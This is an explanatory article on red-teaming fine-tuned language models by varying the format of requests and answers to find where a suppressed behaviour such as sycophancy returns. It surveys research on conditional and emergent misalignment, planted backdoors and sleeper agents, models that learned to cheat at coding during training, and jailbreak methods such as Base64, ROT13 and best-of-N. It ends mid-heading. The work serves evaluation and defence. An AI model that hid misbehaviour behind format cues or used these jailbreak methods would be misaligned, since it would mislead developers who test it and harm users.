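# Red-teaming by systematically varying output format and style

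## Suppressing a behaviour by fine-tuning, and testing whether it is gone

Developers often train a language model to stop doing something, such as flattering its users or explaining how to make a weapon, and then need to find out whether the training worked. A format search repeats requests that the model now handles well in ordinary conversation, but asks for the answer as program code, verse, a filled-in record, or a character's lines in a play. If the old behaviour comes back in any of these formats, the training did not stop it everywhere.

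Format here means the form of a request or answer, as distinct from its substance. It covers genre, layout, persona, language and encoding (such as Morse code). A search's format space is the set of all combinations of format choices it can produce.

### How fine-tuning suppresses a behaviour

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Suppression is fine-tuning meant to stop a model from showing a behaviour it would otherwise show, whether or not it succeeds.

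In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and pair each with a response they would like the model to give. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that response more probable after that prompt. To suppress a behaviour, developers choose prompts that tend to elicit it and pair them with responses that don't show it. *MONICA* (2025), a paper on sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users and side with them), finds that several published remedies work this way, by building a targeted dataset and updating the weights on it. The procedure raises the probability of certain responses to certain prompts without stating a general rule against the behaviour, so its effect on other kinds of prompts depends on how the model generalises.

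In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on responses it generates itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the cycle: developers give the model a prompt, reward signals rate its responses, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Developers can suppress a behaviour by giving a low reward to any response that shows it. This penalty acts only on responses that the model happens to produce during training, and it competes with every other reward. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update whose training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI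 began to withdraw it three days after release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced repairs that included changing the core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

Researchers disagree about how much training from human preferences contributes to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a condition for such training to increase it: sycophantic responses must be over-represented among the high-reward responses that the model already gives. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three models with published training recipes. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Both findings can be true, since a late stage may amplify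 a tendency that earlier stages introduced. An earlier origin makes suppression harder, because a small corrective dataset has to counteract what much larger datasets taught the model. There is no strong reason to expect it to do so evenly across every kind of text the model can write.

### The running example: unwarranted praise

The developers of a hypothetical assistant have fine-tuned it to stop praising users' ideas without reason. Unwarranted praise is harmless and has a workable definition. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) define praise as a positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performance or products. Praise therefore differs from agreement, since a model can disagree with someone and still praise them too much, and from emotional validation, which expresses sympathy without evaluating anything. Whether praise is excessive depends on how good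 the contribution is and what one would expect of the person. Warm congratulations for adding two numbers correctly suit a five-year-old but not an engineer. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore estimate how much praise a situation warrants and subtract that from the praise in the reply to measure the excess.

Suppose a user asks the assistant for an opinion on a plan to rent out folding chairs by the hour in a public park. Before fine-tuning, the assistant opened its reply by calling the plan wonderful. Now it only sets out the price of the chairs, the need for a permit and the competition from free benches. The developers try several hundred similar questions and find no unwarranted praise. Then a programmer requests the same assessment as a structured record, with fields for cost, risk and comment, so that other software can read it. The cost and risk fields are as measured as before, but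 the comment field contains the words "a brilliant and highly original concept".

The underlying request is the same, and a comment field does not need a compliment. A leak is any appearance of the suppressed behaviour that the requested format does not call for. Praise in a birthday ode to the user would not be a leak, because the genre calls for praise. If all the training pairs were conversational, the developers never trained the assistant on what belongs in a comment field.

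### Why plain questions are a small sample

A model can give several hundred clean answers in a test and still produce the behaviour once deployed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. First, evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If every query had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, a test of 1,000 queries would miss it about 99 times in 100, but a million queries from users would produce it about ten times. Second, the test queries may differ in kind from the queries users send.

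The leak in the comment field falls mainly under difference in kind, so a bigger test of the same sort does not help. If the assistant never praises without reason in plain conversation, even a million plain questions will not reveal the leak. Twelve genres, ten layouts, eight personas, six languages and five encodings give 28,800 combinations, and a set of plain questions covers only one. Most of the others are rare in actual use and many are silly, but programmers work with structured records every day.

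In real models, a test result can depend heavily on which inputs the testers choose. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies on moral reasoning but in only 0.3% of its replies to chemistry questions. A developer who had tested only chemistry questions would have concluded that the model hardly ever flatters users. This example varies the subject rather than the format, but testing in only one format is the same sampling mistake.

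OpenAI's tests before the launch of the GPT-4o update failed to catch the model's sycophancy. OpenAI reports that its evaluations generally looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the company later judged that the evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough". The case shows that tests can miss a behaviour, but it isn't evidence about unusual formats, because OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation aimed at sycophancy and users encountered it in ordinary chat. On wording, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 experts, notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

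The assistant's developers want it to be robust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes robustness as behaving as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make the system fail. A test that uses only plain questions includes neither kind of input.

### The red-teaming loop

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines red-teaming as simulating malicious scenarios to find a system's vulnerabilities and test its robustness. Developers normally do this themselves, under controlled conditions. A jailbreak is different: it actually bypasses a model's safety measures, usually with a specially worded prompt. Red-teamers may use jailbreaks among other tools. The word "malicious" makes the definition too narrow for format testing, because the programmer in the example only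 wanted a tidy record.

People can do this work by hand, and they are good at it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) credits human testers with creativity and with a focus on inputs that real users are likely to type. But manual testing is expensive, and *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that it explores only a small slice of the possible prompts, and one that other testers find hard to reproduce. Automated red-teaming hands the work to a program that runs a loop:

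1. Propose a test prompt.
2. Send it to the target model, the model being tested, and collect the reply.
3. Pass the reply to a judge, the classifier, model or person that decides whether it shows the behaviour.
4. Choose the next prompt, with or without regard to the results so far, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A mutation changes the format of a prompt but keeps the underlying request. The budget, N, is the number of variants the search tries for each request. Some searches use an attacker model, which is a language model that writes or revises the test prompts, while others apply changes drawn at random from a list. Lin and colleagues treat red-teaming as a search problem with three parts: a space of possible prompts, a goal, and an operation that turns one prompt into another. For the assistant, the space is the chair-rental request in every available format, the goal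 is a reply with unwarranted praise, and the operation is mutation. Automated methods differ most in step 4.

The judge needs as much scrutiny as the target. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared methods of detecting excessive praise by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen bad reply above a randomly chosen good one; guessing gives 0.5. Against human labels, GPT-5.4 reached 0.700 as a general-purpose judge, and their purpose-built metric reached 0.919. Changes of format make detection harder. A judge that looks for phrases like "great idea" will miss a record that rates a dull plan ten out of ten for originality.

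### Attack success rate

Researchers usually summarise a search by its attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of requests for which at least one variant tested within the budget produced the behaviour. They use the term even for behaviours as mild as flattery.

Suppose the developers take ten requests, each asking for an opinion on a modest idea, and try each one in five formats. Four of the ten ideas draw unwarranted praise in at least one format.

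| Request | Plain question | Letter | Verse | Record | Play scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair rental in a park | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Café that serves only toast | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Subscription for single socks | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Street newsletter | no | no | no | yes | no |
| The other six ideas | no | no | no | no | no |

The judge found unwarranted praise in seven of the target model's 50 replies, or 14%. The ASR is higher, at 40%, because it counts the requests on which at least one variant succeeded, which was four out of 10. It also depends on the budget. With the variants tried from left to right, the ASR is 0% at N = 1 and N = 2, 20% at N = 3, and 40% at N = 4 and N = 5. A larger budget never lowers the ASR. If the developers had tried the record first, the ASR would have been 40% at N = 1.

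An ASR is therefore close to meaningless without the number of tries behind it, and this problem has undermined published comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that reported success rates of 0.89 for one jailbreak method and 0.31 for another on the same model. The 0.89 was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 0.31 on a single response. If one response has probability p of showing the behaviour, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is only 1% and K is 392, that chance is 98%. The gap between the two scores may reflect the number of tries more than the quality of either method.

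Repeated tries also magnify a judge's mistakes, by the same formula. If a judge wrongly flags praise in 2% of clean replies, and its errors are independent, about 10% of clean requests will count as successes at five variants per request, and about 64% at fifty. Even with one try per request, a judge that is equally accurate on two systems does not make their results comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each fail 50% of the time, but a judge that is 80% accurate on both reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it overcounts failures in the first and undercounts them in the second.

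Definitions vary too. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses the same name for the share of prompts in its final collection that elicit unsafe replies. That share should be high because the search keeps the best prompts it finds, so the reported figure of over 90% does not mean that nine requests in ten would succeed.

### From hand-written tests to automated search

Until about 2022, people wrote most tests of this kind by hand, or wrote templates for a program to fill in. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write them instead. It generated half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies as offensive, a total of 18,444. Perez and colleagues noted that if no question had succeeded, that would have been evidence of low risk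 only on the distribution of questions tested. They also trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning. Its questions then drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the training had led it to repeat one successful approach.

Much of the later work tries to keep the success rate without the repetition. The early steps listed in *TriPlay-RL* (2026) include rewards for novel test cases and a search guided by Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing which candidates to try. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) highlights three other designs: GPTFuzz, which mutates a stock of seed prompts; PAIR, whose attacker model revises a prompt based on the target's replies; and Rainbow Teaming, which looks for prompts that are both effective and different from one another. *AutoPI* (2026) deals with attacks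 that plant hostile instructions in material an AI agent reads. It reports that many of the strongest recent attackers in this field use reinforcement learning, and that one of them, GPT-Red, trains by self-play. Coverage, meaning how much of a stated space a search has tested and how thoroughly, has also become an explicit aim in this field. For example, the red-teaming system for Google's Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, although *AutoPI* found no public coverage figures for it.

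## Behaviour that returns only in some formats

The assistant that praises ideas only in comment fields is invented, but researchers have produced real models whose much worse behaviour also appears only in certain formats. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuned models that answered ordinary questions acceptably but gave malicious answers when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told them to write each answer as a Python string. They use "conditional misalignment" to mean misaligned behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. A format that the model saw in training can be such a cue.

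Conditional misalignment is a lasting property of a model, whereas a leak is a single event that may reveal it.

### Rare, planted and relearned behaviour

Testers need a large sample to find a behaviour that is rare in every format. A conditional behaviour appears only in some formats, but it may be frequent there, so a small sample in the right format can reveal it. If an assistant flattered users in one record in three in a given format, ten records in that format would have about a 98% chance of including at least one instance. If a behaviour is conditional and also rare in the right format, testers need both that format and a large sample.

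A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and ties to a chosen trigger. Conditional misalignment looks much the same from outside, but Dubiński and colleagues point out that the model picks it up incidentally from its training data. The difference matters to testers because whoever plants a backdoor knows the trigger and will probably choose one that nobody types by accident, while an incidental cue may be as ordinary as a code template. Honest users can therefore run into incidental cues, and nobody has a record of what those cues are. Planted behaviour can be very persistent. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agent" models whose triggered behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against adversarial prompts. It is less clear whether behaviour tied to incidental cues is equally persistent.

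Further training can also bring back a suppressed behaviour. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on a public set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. The attack success rate on harmful requests rose by 42 percentage points, although the format of those requests had not changed. With another public dataset, the rise was only 5 points. Because the fine-tuning changed the weights, these results do not demonstrate conditional misalignment, which requires changing only the prompt.

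### Insecure code behind a Python template

The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues build on a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. Betley's team fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Two natural remedies are to mix good data into the bad data or to train on good data afterwards.

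Fine-tuning a misaligned model on good data and diluting the bad data with good data both appeared to work against emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score had dropped to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. When they mixed secure and insecure code in the training data, misalignment did not appear until 75% of the code was insecure. But they measured all of this with 44 fairly plain questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

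Dubiński and colleagues diluted the insecure code with ordinary chat, which paired user requests from a public Anthropic dataset with answers from GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes that ranged from no insecure code to only insecure code, with at least three training runs for each mix. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, including how to make money quickly, and collected 100 answers to each. They did this once with no system prompt, which is the standard evaluation, and once with the same questions and a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

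| Insecure code in the mix | Model | Misaligned answers, standard evaluation | Misaligned answers, Python template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A GPT-4o model without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the template, so the template alone does not cause them. When the cue was present, the fine-tuned models showed the whole range of emergent misalignment beyond coding, including harmful advice and support for extreme views. Under the template, reducing the share of insecure code in the training mix from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points, a surprisingly small drop. Even with only 5% insecure code, the template still brought out some misalignment.

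Results varied a lot between questions, which is not visible in the averages. On some questions, the rate of misaligned answers under the template peaked at an intermediate mix and then fell as the share of insecure code rose. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three mixes, and the confidence intervals for the peak and trough did not overlap. A single question is therefore a poor guide to how much conditional misalignment a model has, even when the tester has found the right format.

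For the other remedy, they trained models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of benign chat. Afterwards, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was near zero under the standard evaluation but 0.41% under the template, about ten times as high. The misaligned answers under the template came from only two of the eight questions. Because the behaviour was rare as well as conditional, a tester who had guessed the right format and collected 100 answers would still have seen no misaligned answers about two times in three. This is much weaker evidence than the results on dilution, because the later training had clearly removed most of the problem.

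The cue can also be a topic. In a separate experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the generic questions, but it sometimes gave them when the questions mentioned the sea. The rate reached 8.7% for a question about boredom on a fishing trip. A search that varied only format would have missed this behaviour.

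Some models show little or no effect. Betley and colleagues built a control dataset in which the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, and found no misalignment in models trained on it. When Dubiński and colleagues retested such models with prompts that imitated the teaching context, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

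### A persona behind answer tags

In another 2025 paper, Betley and colleagues made a model's persona depend on the format a prompt asked for. They wrote 90 questions with answers that fit the biography of Adolf Hitler, most of them innocuous on their own (his favourite composer was Wagner). Every question included an instruction to put the answer between fixed start and end tags. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The model normally identified itself as ChatGPT, but when a prompt asked for the tags, it identified itself as Hitler in 31% of replies and also gave misaligned answers to other questions. This is a backdoor because the researchers chose the trigger, but a developer could easily and accidentally produce something similar by adding a small batch of data from a supplier with an unusual house layout.

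Dubiński and colleagues used this dataset to test a third remedy, inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to each training example that makes the unwanted behaviour look like something the user or developer asked for, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. They leave the instruction out when they deploy the model. For the persona, the instruction was to take on an unexpected character in role-play. With no system prompt, seven of the ten inoculated models then gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of replies, even with the tags. With the inoculation instruction back in place, the rate was close to 100%, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character brought the persona back in some models. The results varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation instruction left a much narrower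 set of triggers.

Training on insecure code gave similar results. After inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when merely instructed in its system prompt to be honest or to seek the truth. These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Two changes to the training reduced misaligned replies. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies to 11.6% of questions under the inoculation instruction when trained on its own outputs, compared with 21.6% when trained on another model's. Training data with written-out reasoning lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%.

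Dubiński and colleagues describe their small-scale supervised fine-tuning as a toy setting, and they did not test reinforcement learning. They think all three remedies may still be worth using, because they reduce misbehaviour overall. For a more realistic case, they point to work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that had learned to cheat at coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model acted as an agent. Chatting and acting as an agent differ in much more than format, but here too the misalignment was gone from tests that resembled the safety training and remained in others. This happened in a training process close to the ones companies use.

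### How a format becomes a cue

In *Jailbroken*, a study of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the earliest systematic explanation. Pre-training covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can follow requests in forms that its safety training never covered. They called this mismatched generalisation. Their main example was Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, and they also listed unusual output formats such as JSON, a common layout for structured records. They expected that the problem could get worse in larger models, which pick up more forms in pre-training, unless developers extend safety training to match.

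Mismatched generalisation attributes leaks to gaps in the corrective data. It predicts that the assistant may praise ideas in a comment field because none of the corrective examples was a record. It does not explain why a model would behave worse in one untrained format than in another, or why GPT-4o misbehaves under the Python template only after training on insecure code. To explain these differences, one has to look at what the training data contain.

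Fine-tuning can make the training responses more probable by changing the model's behaviour everywhere, or only where some feature of the prompt predicts the change. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on insecure code does both, and that benign data mostly undo the general change. The conditional change presumably remains because ordinary chat contains few code templates, so training on it has little effect on how the model responds to them.

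Xiao and colleagues tested an idea based on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning may teach a model to imitate the style of good answers without teaching it any deeper principle of safety. They reasoned that a model trained on many harmless requests for lists may come to treat a request for a list as a sign of harmlessness. They call this kind of training superficial style alignment.

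Xiao and colleagues first took 2,134 harmful requests from seven public benchmarks and separated the style pattern (for instance, the words asking for a list) from the harmful subject. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the full request than with the subject alone. The comparison is imperfect because the subject alone is often just a noun phrase, which a model may refuse or comply with for reasons unrelated to style. However, they report that the effect also appeared in a separate, controlled test with style patterns they had written themselves.

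Their training experiment is more convincing because it varies the suspected cause. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, written as requests for a list, as requests for a poem, or in the original mixture of styles. They then tested each model on harmful requests in every style. Compliance rose in all cases, but it rose most when the training and test styles matched. Whether the style words came at the beginning or the end of the request made little difference. Replacing half of the styled examples with plain ones reduced the effect.

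In a larger version of the experiment, researchers trained the same model on 10,000 harmless requests for poems, after which its attack success rate on harmful requests for poems rose by 39 percentage points. When they added 50 safety examples in assorted styles, the rate still rose by 17 points. When the 50 safety examples were phrased as requests for poems, it did not rise. Both sets were the same size, so the difference must come from their style. This suggests that a few corrective records could do more to correct the assistant's behaviour in the comment field than many more corrective conversations.

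### Tracing failures back to batches of training data

Companies assemble fine-tuning data from many separate batches, which might teach code, mathematics or polite refusal, and each batch tends to have its own wording and layout. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model learns the accidental link between a batch's layout and the behaviour it contains. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Haiku 4.5 said no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They found such failures with an automated search called SURF. To look for the origin of these failures, they built another tool, TURF, and applied it to Tülu 3, whose developers have published all of its training data.

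TURF needs some preparation. A language model writes ten short descriptions of each prompt in the training data and ten of each response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". The tool sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups of similar meaning. Given a prompt and a faulty reply, it then does the following:

1. One judge describes the reply without knowing what is wrong with it. Another, who does know, picks out the descriptions that best account for the fault.
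2. The tool retrieves the 1,000 response descriptions in the training data that are most similar to these.
3. It looks up the prompts that belong to those responses and counts how often each group of prompt descriptions occurs among them.
4. It compares the counts for the groups that fit the faulty case's own prompt. The group with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

The judge in step 1 is not told the fault because, when Murray and colleagues used a single judge that was told, it tended to produce useless descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".

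Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elevated language. TURF linked this to formal vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The model may therefore respond with code when a prompt contains the word, even if the question is about something unrelated, such as grammar.

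Other links between format and behaviour made Tülu 3 less accurate. In one batch of its mathematics training problems, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics batches, and 65% of the responses used a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to that tool, so it can only make up the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems without changing their content, the model tried to use the tool 50% more often and got more answers wrong. They also gave 1,500 reasoning questions the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for answers of a word or two. Its replies became 70% shorter and its accuracy dropped by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, hardly changed.

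A count of 831 out of 1,000 still shows only a correlation. To test for a causal link, Murray and colleagues altered the training data and retrained the model. One batch of about 11,000 prompts was meant to teach Tülu 3 to push back against users and be less sycophantic. Around 250 of these were questions about when someone invented something they had not invented, paired with responses that corrected the mistake. The trained model also denied true claims in the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It did so less often when the researchers removed those examples or added questions with true premises and straightforward answers. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

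The researchers ran a similar test on a harmless behaviour. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". In the training data, 93% of responses to problems in that layout contain the phrase. When the researchers deleted the phrase from all of those responses, the model trained on the edited data never used it, which rules out pre-training as the source.

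The batch on pushing back illustrates a risk in trying to suppress flattery. The model may learn the correction only for the format of the corrective data. The assistant could become stern in conversation, even about excellent ideas, and still flatter people in records.

Murray and colleagues followed several of these links through later preference training and reinforcement learning. The links sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened, but generally did not disappear. They also persisted in versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Putting other text before the prompt weakened them, as did the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. A tester who sends prompts with nothing before them may therefore find more failures than users of the finished product would.

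Tülu 3's unwanted code and missing workings show that format can control behaviour, but neither was a suppressed behaviour, so they don't show how often format undoes a suppression. Correlations in training data also don't always do damage. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with irrelevant patterns planted in 10% or 90% of the data, for example by making sure that correct answers contained a date. Across nine datasets and three training methods, accuracy often fell at the higher level, but in several cases it stayed the same or rose. Nobody can yet predict which accidental patterns a model will pick up.

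### The argument from clean standard tests

A developer who concludes from clean standard tests that a behaviour is gone relies on four premises:

1. The model gave no bad answers in the standard tests.
2. The judge would have recognised a bad answer.
3. The tests collected enough answers to reveal any rate worth worrying about.
4. The model behaves on other prompts as it does on the test prompts.

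It follows that the model hardly ever shows the behaviour, and the developer concludes that the behaviour is gone.

The GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code gave almost no bad answers in the standard evaluation, but the rate was 22.3% when a template required the answer to be a Python string. The judging was good enough to detect many bad answers under the template. The sample was also large enough, since 800 clean answers would give 95% confidence that the true rate on those questions, asked in that way, is below 0.4%. The mistake lies in assuming that the standard result holds for other prompts, and a better judge or another ten thousand plain questions would not have corrected it.

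The premise is sometimes true, as it was for GPT-4o, which showed almost none of the behaviour in the teaching experiment, with or without the cue. GPT-4.1 showed more of it in at least one of those conditions. But the standard evaluation gave nearly the same result for both models, so a developer who relied on it could not have distinguished them.

A wider range of standard tests may not be enough. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned models on advice that was appropriate in its context, such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding, then asked them about fairness between men and women at work and in other areas of life. Llama-3-8B's share of misaligned answers rose from 3.4% to 51.1%, but was only 1.8% on the general questions used to detect emergent misalignment. The cue here is a similarity between subjects,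 so a search over formats would not cover it. The result still shows that a suite of general tests can miss a large failure, and that checking the training data for bad examples can miss it too, because this data contained none.

Even if all four premises hold, the last step, from "the model hardly ever shows the behaviour" to "the behaviour is gone", is doubtful. The models that Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned initially had low attack success rates on the original requests, but training on some ordinary instruction data raised those rates sharply. Test results apply only to the weights tested, so developers who intend to train the model again need to retest it afterwards.

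Knowledge of the training data would help support the premise about other prompts, because testers could see which formats came with bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone without this knowledge would guess the cues, and they think an exhaustive search for them may be impractical. Testers could also look inside the model. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature associated with toxic characters that became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their question-based tests still gave a score of 0%. However, they already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and they warn that unknown problems may be harder to detect this way.

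The remaining option is to try many formats, which is more likely to work when the cue that triggers the behaviour is a common one. Almost any tester would include program code, and a few dozen answers in that format would have exposed the model trained on 20% insecure code. A tester would be very unlikely to try the particular pair of tags that brought out the Hitler persona.

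## What a format mutation may change, and when the result counts as a leak

A tester who searches over many formats needs one rule for what may change in a prompt and another for which replies count as leaks. The tester can change the form of the request, for example by putting the question about chair rental into verse, or leave the question in plain prose and ask for the answer in verse. Published work often merges these two kinds of change, but the survey by Lin and colleagues lists disguised inputs separately from constraints on the output. The Base64 experiments by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt covered both kinds. Some prompts were themselves in Base64, some asked for a reply in Base64, and some told the model not to reply in it.

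If an unfamiliar form of request sets off the leak, developers need corrective examples with more varied questions, whereas if an unfamiliar form of answer does, they need examples with more varied replies. The Python template used by Dubiński and colleagues changed the form of the answer, because their questions stayed the same. A model may answer a verse question in verse unless the prompt asks for prose, so a test that doesn't specify the answer's form can change both forms without the tester noticing.

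### Six axes and a small format space

Length is a useful addition to the five axes of format already mentioned, since a ten-word limit leaves room for some things and not others. For the chair-rental question, the developers might allow these forms of answer:

| Axis | What it sets | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | the kind of text | explanation, letter, verse, play scene |
| Layout | the arrangement on the page | paragraphs, bulleted list, record with named fields |
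| Persona | who appears to be speaking | the assistant, an accountant, a park-keeper |
| Language | the words | English, French |
| Encoding | the signs that stand for the words | ordinary letters, Morse code |
| Length | the amount of text | one sentence, one page |

Genre and layout are separate axes because a letter can contain a bulleted list, and a record can have verse in its comment field.

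Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 288 forms of answer, but some make no sense. A play scene needs more than one sentence, which rules out 36 combinations. Morse code has no line breaks for lists or records, which rules out 96. Twelve combinations break both rules, so 120 drop out and 168 remain. The request can also be in prose or verse, in English or French, and in ordinary letters or Morse code, which makes eight forms of request. Multiplying 8 by 168 gives 1,344 variants of one question about folding chairs.

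A tester who changes one thing at a time from a plain baseline needs only 14 variants: the baseline, ten changes to the answer and three to the request. But this method can't find a leak that requires two changes together. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) reports that combinations did better than their parts. With GPT-4o-mini, a hypothetical framing written in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, scored 0.8 out of 1. Encoding alone scored about 0.4 on most models, the score for an ambiguous reply. The evidence is thin because Mitra used a single placeholder request and a judge that looked for refusal phrases. That judge misclassified about 12% of the 50 replies Mitra checked by hand.

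The order of mutations can matter. A program can translate the question into French and then encode it in Morse code, but in the reverse order the translator receives dots and dashes. Mitra's program avoids this problem by storing each test as a list of choices, including a strategy, an encoding and a persona. A mutation changes one entry, and the program then rewrites the whole prompt from scratch, so the new prompt is always well formed.

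### What a mutation must preserve

A valid mutation keeps the meaning of the request and leaves the target able to understand and answer it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) similarly requires a request to remain intelligible and its intent recognisable after random changes that scramble letters, switch capitals and alter characters. Three changes that are harmless separately may together make a sentence unreadable.

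A format mutation can easily change a request's meaning by accident. "Write a glowing letter about my plan" asks for praise, and so does "reply as my greatest admirer". Adding ten years of hard work to the user's story changes the facts, and perhaps how much encouragement is reasonable. Swapping the task also breaks the rule. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fu and colleagues in which models were less safe when summarising or translating hazardous material than when answering questions about it. That finding is useful, but a user who wants a translation is making a different request from one who wants an opinion. One simple check is to show the mutated request to someone who hasn't seen the original and ask them to restate it plainly.

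The target's reply must also be readable for the test to count. Suppose the assistant receives the question in Morse code and returns letters that spell nothing. The reply contains no assessment, so the lack of praise doesn't show that the suppression held. Even if the word "genius" appeared among the letters, it wouldn't be a leak. The developers should record the reply as no result. If 60 of 100 Morse replies are garbled and four of the others contain unwarranted praise, the leak rate is 4% of all replies but 10% of the readable ones. Reporting only the 4% would count the garbled replies as successes for the fine-tuning.

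An automated judge may accept a meaningless reply. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of models that check other models' answers, reports that on average Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted 80.6% of "answers" that were only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Testers can check beforehand whether the target can use a format by asking it a question with a known answer. For example, if it can't reply in Morse code that the plan proposes to rent folding chairs, its assessments in Morse code are of no use.

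### Prose against verse

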